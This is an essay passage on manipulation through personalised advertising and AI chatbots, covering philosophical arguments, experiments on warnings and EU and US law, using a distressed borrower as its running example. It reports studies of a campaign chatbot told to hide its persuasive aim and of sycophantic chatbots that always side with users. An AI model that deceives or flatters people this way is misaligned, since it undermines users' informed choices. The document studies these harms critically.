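A good salesperson watches the customer's face and changes the pitch, and few people think this destroys the customer's autonomy. Holmen describes a shop assistant who remembers that a customer always buys shoes with laces and offers him laces with a new pair. The assistant has predicted the customer's preferences without his consent but has done nothing wrong. Holmen concludes that personalised adverts are no worse for autonomy than generic ones.

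Vold and Whittlestone reply that personalisation makes deception easier. A politician could tell one group of voters that she supports gun control and another that she opposes it, which would be hard in a single speech to everyone. Yeung points to the difference in power. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a platform can adjust what millions of people see, and those people know very little about how.

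Holmen is right that personalisation is not wrong in itself. But the shop assistant used a customer's preference, and a system can also use a weakness, as an assistant would by offering credit to a customer because the customer is drunk. Personalisation makes such cases much more common. Suppose 5% of people are frightened about money on a given night. A lender that sends 10,000 offers at random reaches about 500 of them. If it can choose recipients so that 80% are frightened, it reaches 8,000, which is 16 times as many, though the wrong to each person may be the same.

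### Do small effects leave people free?

Another objection is that personalised messages rarely change what people do. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* cites evidence on the effectiveness of targeted advertising as one reason to reject the common argument that people have little or no control over such influence.

Benn and Lazar argue that manipulation is more serious if it is more successful and if it leads to a much worse choice. Targeted adverts usually have a small chance of swaying any one person, and often they only move that person from one product to another. Benn and Lazar expect people to be harder to sway when more is at stake, as with a loan.

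Benn and Lazar also argue that manipulation is less wrong when it is unlikely to work, even if it succeeds, because such an attempt shows less disrespect than one that is almost certain to work. Suppose a lender sends a manipulative offer to 10,000 people and sways 100 of them. Benn and Lazar think a successful attempt cannot be much worse than a failed one with the same odds. So if the 100 had as serious a complaint as victims of a method that almost always works, the other 9,900 would have nearly as serious a complaint, which is implausible.

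The argument's weak point is its claim that success makes little difference, which anyone who thinks results matter a great deal can reject. One of the 100 may spend years repaying the loan, while one of the 9,900 has only deleted an email.

Benn and Lazar still see a problem with such influence. They call it *stochastic manipulation*, meaning that it is unlikely to change any particular person's behaviour but reliably changes a group's. The lender can count on about 100 extra borrowers even though it cannot control Ruth. A few companies can use the same method to affect elections and markets. People who believe that others are being manipulated may also stop trusting public debate, even if the methods hardly work. On this view, the main problem is that a few people have too much power over everyone else.

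The assumption that the effects are small is also weaker than it was in 2021, when Benn and Lazar wrote mainly about adverts and feeds. The chatbots in the sponsored-book experiments had a large effect, and even when the average effect is small, the effect on a few people can be large.

### When loss of autonomy becomes discrimination

In *Five fears about mass predictive personalisation in an age of surveillance capitalism*, Yeung (2018) expects personalisation to serve a company's most desirable customers well and expose others to exploitation. People who know little about a product or have poor digital skills are less likely to compare offers, so companies can give them worse deals. If these disadvantages are more common in a protected group, that group will be exploited more.

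Suppose a lender sends a timed offer to anyone whose searches suggest panic about money. Groups A and B each contain 100,000 people, but A is poorer, so 2% of A and 1% of B receive an offer on an average night. The lender applies the same rule to everyone but manipulates twice as many people in A. If the offer is also twice as likely to work on people in A, because fewer of them have savings or relatives who could help, they take out four times as many of these loans as people in B.

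This could be disparate impact, and the lender would struggle to justify making money by impairing people's judgement. It would be disparate treatment if the lender chose people because of their race. Vold and Whittlestone give the example of aiming alcohol and tobacco adverts at minority ethnic groups because those groups consume more of these products.

Failing to show someone an option can also be discrimination. Ruth has only a weak complaint if the platform merely failed to show her the traineeship, but a stronger one if it showed the advert to men with the same interests and qualifications, because it then gave them a chance that it denied her. Discrimination and limits on autonomy can reinforce each other. A group that sees fewer adverts for jobs and more for expensive loans has fewer alternatives to borrowing, which makes the loans harder to refuse.

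Equal treatment would not make the manipulation acceptable. The lender could remove the difference between the groups by manipulating more people, sending timed offers to another 1,000 people in B. A regulator could instead stop lenders from advertising to anyone who seems frightened about money. That would protect more people in A than in B, but it would also hide affordable loans from more people in A. An audit that counted only the loan adverts each group saw would not show whether the people in A had escaped exploitation or lost a useful option.

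## Warnings, user controls and legal limits on manipulation

To time an expensive loan offer to Ruth's worst night, a lender needs data about her, a system that picks the message and the moment, and a screen to show her the offer. Lawmakers, designers and Ruth herself can intervene at each of these points, or afterwards if she regrets signing. Earlier protections require less of her when she is frightened, but they also block some adverts she would have found useful.

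### Before a company collects data

Californians can tell companies not to sell or share their personal data. To avoid repeating this on every website, they can turn on Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that attaches the request to everything the browser sends. Companies covered by California's privacy law must obey the request.

In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) checked whether opting out works. In late 2025 their software visited 7,896 popular websites from Californian internet addresses, first without opting out and then using three opt-out methods in turn: turning on Global Privacy Control, using the websites' own consent tools, and supplying the standard codes that websites use to tell advertisers about an opt-out.

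With any of these methods, the websites loaded only slightly fewer advertising resources, such as tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit to an advertiser. One reason is that 82.7% of the advertisers never received a code. But Global Privacy Control sends its signal directly to every company the browser contacts, so missing codes can't be the whole explanation. Some advertisers may have recorded the visits without using them for targeting, which an outside test cannot detect.

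European law instead generally requires a website to get consent before it places a tracking cookie on someone's device, though companies often ignore this rule too. Studies that Aziz and Wilson review found that 40% to 92% of websites, depending on the sample, set such cookies before visitors had agreed.

Default settings matter because few people change them. In 2020 the marketing researchers Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that people who had opted out through the American advertising industry's scheme accounted for only 0.23% of advert impressions. By contrast, in 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps, and most estimates suggested that a majority refused.

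The design of a consent banner also affects how many people consent. In a 2020 experiment, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A high consent rate is therefore weak evidence that people want personalised adverts.

### Adverts that match the page instead of the person

A website with no data about Ruth can still show her an advert for evening classes beside an article on bookkeeping. This is *contextual advertising*, which chooses adverts by the content of the page. It usually earns websites less than advertising based on personal profiles.

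The best evidence on the cost comes from an experiment in which Google randomly left tracking cookies on for some Chrome users and turned them off for others. According to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*, the university's researchers analysed 200 million advert impressions from the experiment and found that removing third-party cookies cut websites' advertising revenue by about 35% worldwide and 66% in the European Union. A third group had Privacy Sandbox, Google's attempt to replace cookies with more private tools, which recovered only about 4% of the lost revenue. Google has since abandoned Privacy Sandbox.

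The Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped pay for the research. The estimate may also overstate what a general ban would cost, because advertisers in the experiment could shift spending to users who still had cookies. If nobody had cookies, some of that money would probably return to adverts without tracking.

Contextual advertising doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *AI-Driven Contextual Advertising* (2022) points out that members of a group often read similar things, so the page can act as a proxy for the group. If women make up 70% of a website's readers, an advert shown to every reader will reach an audience that is 70% women. The arrest-record adverts that Sweeney studied appeared beside searches for typically Black names, and showing them required no profile of the person searching.

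It doesn't prevent exploitation either. A page about borrowing with a poor credit record attracts people who are short of money, and a lender can advertise there. The lender would learn less about Ruth this way than from a profile, but could still reach her on the night she is frightened.

### European limits on profiling

In the EU, Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for every use of personal data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not use its business interest as that ground for personalising adverts without users' consent.

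Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for sensitive data, including data about health, race and religion. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that these rules also cover data from which someone could infer such a trait, so a list of pages a person has liked can be sensitive even if no single page is. But Article 9 does not list debt, low income or fear as sensitive traits.

Under Article 21, anyone can stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, without giving a reason. Ruth could use this right against the lender only if she knew it had a profile of her.

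Article 22 generally protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Most adverts have no such effect, but guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 give an example very close to Ruth's case. Someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans may accept one and fall further into debt, so the targeting might count as a decision that significantly affects them.

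The Digital Services Act (DSA) adds two bans for online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Article 26(3) forbids them to show adverts based on profiling that uses data the GDPR classes as sensitive, even if the user consents. Article 28(2) forbids adverts based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Neither ban covers adverts on a lender's own website, or adverts that target adults based on their debts.

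### Political adverts after the 2025 rules

Europe's strictest targeting rules apply to political adverts. Since October 2025, Regulation 2024/900 has allowed campaigns and platforms to use personal data to target or deliver these adverts online only under three main conditions. The company must have collected the data directly from the person, the person must have explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising, and the profile must not use sensitive data. The regulation also protects people who are more than a year below voting age.

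These conditions would rule out the sale in Kaptein and Eckles's scenario, in which a bookshop sells a customer's persuasion profile to a political party. They would also make it hard to choose adverts for someone by inferring their politics from their likes. Every political advert must carry a label and name its sponsor. If it uses personal data for targeting, it must also come with an explanation of the main criteria and the logic behind them.

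Google and Meta stopped accepting political adverts in the EU shortly before the regulation took full effect, rather than adapt their systems to it. They said the regulation was unworkable or created too much legal uncertainty. Meta also stopped accepting adverts on social issues, so charities as well as political parties lost a way to reach people.

The withdrawal protects people from paid microtargeting on the largest platforms more completely than the regulation required. But a small party that could once reach local voters for a few hundred euros now has to rely on unpaid posts, whose reach depends on the platforms' systems. Those systems still personalise ordinary political posts. Nobody has yet published a convincing estimate of whether the withdrawal made election campaigns fairer.

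### Learning to recognise a targeted advert

Training could help people after an advert has reached them. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tested a short exercise on 284 women in Britain. They showed each woman ten beauty adverts, five that Matz and colleagues had written for extraverts and five for introverts, and asked her which ones targeted her personality.

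Before seeing the adverts, half the women completed a questionnaire about extraversion and received their score. The others did the same for an unrelated trait. The women who had learned their extraversion score were right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the others. Guessing would have scored about 50%.

A second experiment, with 544 women, tested which part of the exercise mattered. Accuracy was 72% among participants who read a description of extraversion, little different from the 70% among those who read about an unrelated trait. It rose to 83% among those who completed the extraversion questionnaire without receiving a score. Thinking about their own personality seems to have helped participants more than reading about the advertiser's method.

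The exercise prepared people for one trait that the researchers knew in advance. A real system might use hundreds of details, or choose an advert because it worked on similar people, without anyone knowing which trait was responsible. The women also knew that some of the adverts targeted them, whereas people scrolling through a feed don't usually think about targeting.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured whether people noticed targeting but did not measure whether they resisted it. A woman who correctly recognises that a lipstick advert targets extraverts like her may still buy the lipstick, possibly with good reason.

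### Whether warnings weaken tailored adverts

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested resistance more directly. They recruited people in Britain who scored especially high or low on openness to experience, and showed each person the text of 15 real political adverts from Facebook. Ten adverts matched the person's openness and five did not. Before five of the matching adverts, a popup warned that the advert might be the result of psychological microtargeting. Participants rated each advert's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

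| Study | People | Mismatched adverts | Matched adverts | Matched adverts with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Second | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Third | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The warnings barely lowered the ratings, and the reduction was statistically significant only in the third study. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advert suited them.

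The researchers also tested whether the effect of the warnings was small enough to ignore, and concluded that it was in all three studies. But they counted any effect below 0.126 points as negligible, while matching the adverts raised ratings by only about 0.2 points. A warning could therefore have removed more than half of the advantage and still have counted as negligible. The studies show that the warnings did not eliminate the benefit of matching, but they provide weaker evidence that the warnings were useless.

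The comparison was with mismatched adverts, so the advantage does not measure the gain from tailoring. The ratings also may not reflect any change in people's opinions.

### Warnings about chatbots

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, relies partly on labels. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the idea in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* a few days before the rule took effect.

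In one experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a political policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second group saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its aim.

| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
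|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone had almost no effect, probably because 98% to 99% of participants realised they were talking to an AI even without it. Revealing the instructions halved the AI's persuasive effect. People who saw them argued back more and thought worse of the campaign.

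This is the strongest evidence that a warning can reduce influence as well as change how people see it. But the chatbot still moved opinions by 6.3 points, and the warning may become less effective as people get used to it. The warning also depends on the campaign being honest. A company that tells its chatbot to hide its aim is unlikely to publish that instruction unless a regulator can inspect the system and punish false statements.

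Other experiments with explicit warnings have been less encouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version that also mentioned harm to relationships.

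Both banners made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective. Neither reliably made them less sure they were in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. However, the data are still compatible with the stronger banner having reduced people's certainty by up to 0.20 standard deviations, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

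The "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment did not clearly reduce the chatbot's influence either. Wei and colleagues note that, similarly, disclosure in earlier research changed people's opinions of AI-written content more readily than it changed what they selected or shared.

One explanation for the different results is that people could learn from the campaign's instructions exactly which conclusion to guard against. Someone who knows that a chatbot is meant to persuade her to support a tax can discount its arguments for that tax. If she is warned that a chatbot may flatter her, she can't tell from the warning which of its comments are flattery, and she may want to believe them. No experiment has compared these kinds of warning on the same decision.

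### European bans on manipulation

Some rules forbid manipulation instead of requiring a notice. Article 25 of the DSA prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, for example by making one option much harder to choose than another. The article excludes practices that the GDPR or consumer law already covers, which makes its reach hard to predict.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to businesses of all kinds. Under Articles 8 and 9, a sales practice can be illegal if harassment, coercion or undue influence seriously limits a customer's freedom to choose. Courts must consider whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. Legislators wrote this rule in 2005 with pushy salespeople in mind, but it also describes a system that times its sales pitch to the moment a customer panics.

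The AI Act contains two further bans, which have applied since February 2025. The first, Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if all of the following are true:

- The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
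- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and significant harm is again at least reasonably likely. It doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique, so, like Klenk's account of manipulation, it can cover a company that exploits someone openly.

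Both bans are narrower than the philosophical definitions. The health app's reminder to Ruth about her tablets might be manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition, but it would not be illegal under either article because it does her no significant harm. The harm thresholds keep ordinary advertising legal. They also mean that the bans don't cover a system that takes a few euros from each of a million people, unless a regulator can show that the harm to individuals or to the group is significant.

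### How American law differs

The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI, but the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. An accurate offer is unlikely to be deceptive, so a case about Ruth's loan would probably depend on unfairness.

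The Consumer Financial Protection Act also forbids lenders from engaging in "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's inability to protect her own interests. This comes closer to banning exploitation than anything in the FTC's rules. Since early 2025, however, the Trump administration has been trying to shrink the federal bureau that enforces the act.

In the US, extra protection for children mainly covers younger ones. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites that are aimed at children under 13, or that know they have users that young, to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal data. Changes that took effect in 2025 require separate consent before a website gives a child's data to other companies for targeted advertising. The law does not cover teenagers, although some states restrict targeted adverts to them.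 In the EU, the DSA's ban covers everyone under 18, and a parent cannot waive it.

For adults, American privacy law depends on the state. California and 18 other states have general online privacy laws, according to Aziz and Wilson. Most of these laws let people opt out of targeted advertising, so someone who never finds the setting can still be shown targeted ads.

### One loan offer under each set of rules

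Suppose Ruth lives in the EU, and a lender's AI system sends her the offer timed to her distress. The offer arrives at one in the morning and accurately describes a €2,000 loan at a high interest rate, in words chosen to suit her. The table shows how each rule might apply. The last two rows assume she lives in the United States instead.

| Rule | Does it cover the offer? | Main point to prove |
|---|---|---|
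| GDPR, legal grounds | Yes | The lender must show that it had consent or another valid ground for using her searches |
| GDPR, sensitive data | Only if the data reveal something like depression | The lender used such data without a valid exception |
| GDPR, automated decisions | Possibly | No person was meaningfully involved, and the offer affected her significantly |
| DSA, profiling ban | Only on a platform, and only with sensitive data | The platform used such data to select her |
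| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Possibly | The lender knowingly exploited her distress and put undue pressure on her |
| AI Act, manipulative techniques | Possibly | The technique caused her to take a loan that she would not otherwise have taken, with significant harm likely |
| AI Act, vulnerability | Probably, if she is in serious debt | The system exploited her situation and distorted her behaviour, with significant harm likely |
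| US rule on unfair practices | Possibly | She suffered substantial injury that she could not reasonably avoid |
| US rule on abusive practices | Possibly | The lender took unreasonable advantage of her inability to protect herself |

The GDPR's requirement for a legal ground is the easiest to use, because the lender has to show that it had one. But if Ruth once clicked "accept" on a clear consent banner, the lender may be able to rely on her consent. The main dispute would then be whether she agreed to this particular use.

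The AI Act's second ban fits the facts best. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission gives the example of an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor neighbourhoods who are in dire financial situations. Under the guidelines, temporary circumstances such as heavy debt can also count. Fear alone probably would not, because the article refers to a social or economic situation. If Ruth has savings and is merely anxious, she may fall outside the ban.

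What the lender knew would be especially hard to establish, since its system, like the betting company's, may never have labelled anyone as vulnerable. A regulator could argue that the lender must have known why the system worked, but no court has settled how far that argument applies.

The second is what effect the timing had. Suppose 2% of people like Ruth accept the offer at an ordinary time, and 3% accept it when the system detects fear. If the timing deters nobody, it caused a third of the loans made when the system detected fear. Each of those borrowers could show only a one in three chance that she would not otherwise have borrowed, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that many courts use. A regulator has an easier task because it can show an effect across thousands of people, but it would need the lender's own experiments or the power to order new ones.

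Ruth also has a remedy that requires no proof of manipulation. European credit law gives most borrowers 14 days to withdraw from a loan without giving a reason, but they must repay the money with interest for the days they had it. If Ruth has already spent the money on an unpaid bill, this right may be of little use to her. The latest version of the law, which applies from 20 November 2026, also requires lenders to tell people when automated processing of their data has produced a personalised offer.

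### What regulators have enforced

Authorities have mostly punished companies for how they obtained data or designed their websites, which is easier to prove than an effect on someone's mind. Ireland's data protection regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 for analysing users' behaviour and targeting adverts without a valid legal ground. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X. The reasons included the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark, which users could buy although it looked like proof of identity, and the poor quality of its public archive of adverts.

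In the United States, Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $275 million over children's privacy and $245 million over designs that tricked players into buying things. Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement in 2025 after the FTC accused it of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without clear consent and making it hard to cancel.

Two smaller cases involved conduct closer to exploiting vulnerable people. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC said the company had shared customers' health information with advertising platforms despite promising to keep it private. In 2025 the health website Healthline paid California $1.55 million over claims that its opt-outs did not work and that it had shared the titles of articles people read, which could suggest a diagnosis. Both cases concerned data sharing, and neither required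 proof that an advert had manipulated anyone.

No regulator appears to have fined a company under the AI Act's two bans on manipulation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the law's first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI laboratories. The lack of manipulation cases could mean that the bans deter companies, that the harm threshold excludes most of what they do, or that nobody knows enough about how their systems work to complain. Public evidence does not show which of these explanations is right.

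### Changes now under discussion in Europe

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the main changes. Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every business that sells to consumers online. Article 12 would do the same for the Digital Services Act's bans on profiling minors and using sensitive data for adverts. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements across several countries.

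The proposal would also widen who counts as vulnerable. The current directive mentions age, infirmity and credulity, and Article 5(3) would add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This would help Ruth, who may be vulnerable for only one night. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change as recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

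The new advertising rules would help Ruth less. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A lender that used Ruth's debts to choose an advert would not break that article. Article 13 would forbid harmful personalised prices for people whom a business knows to be vulnerable. It might apply if the lender raised her interest rate, but only if the lender was reasonably certain she was vulnerable, and it would have no duty to collect data to check. Leaving out that duty avoids giving companies an excuse for more profiling, but it also rewards a lender for not finding out why its system works.

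A separate package, the Digital Omnibus, would loosen parts of the existing rules. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to reduce companies' costs by amending the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. A narrower definition could exclude some profiles that persuasion systems label with a code instead of a name.

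Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, so the final text could be quite different. The AI Act has already changed. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that a new ban concerning sexual images made without consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban does not address persuasion.

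Parliament and the member states must still agree to the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Until then, a case about an offer like Ruth's would have to rely on the 2005 directive, the GDPR and the AI Act's untested ban on exploiting vulnerability.
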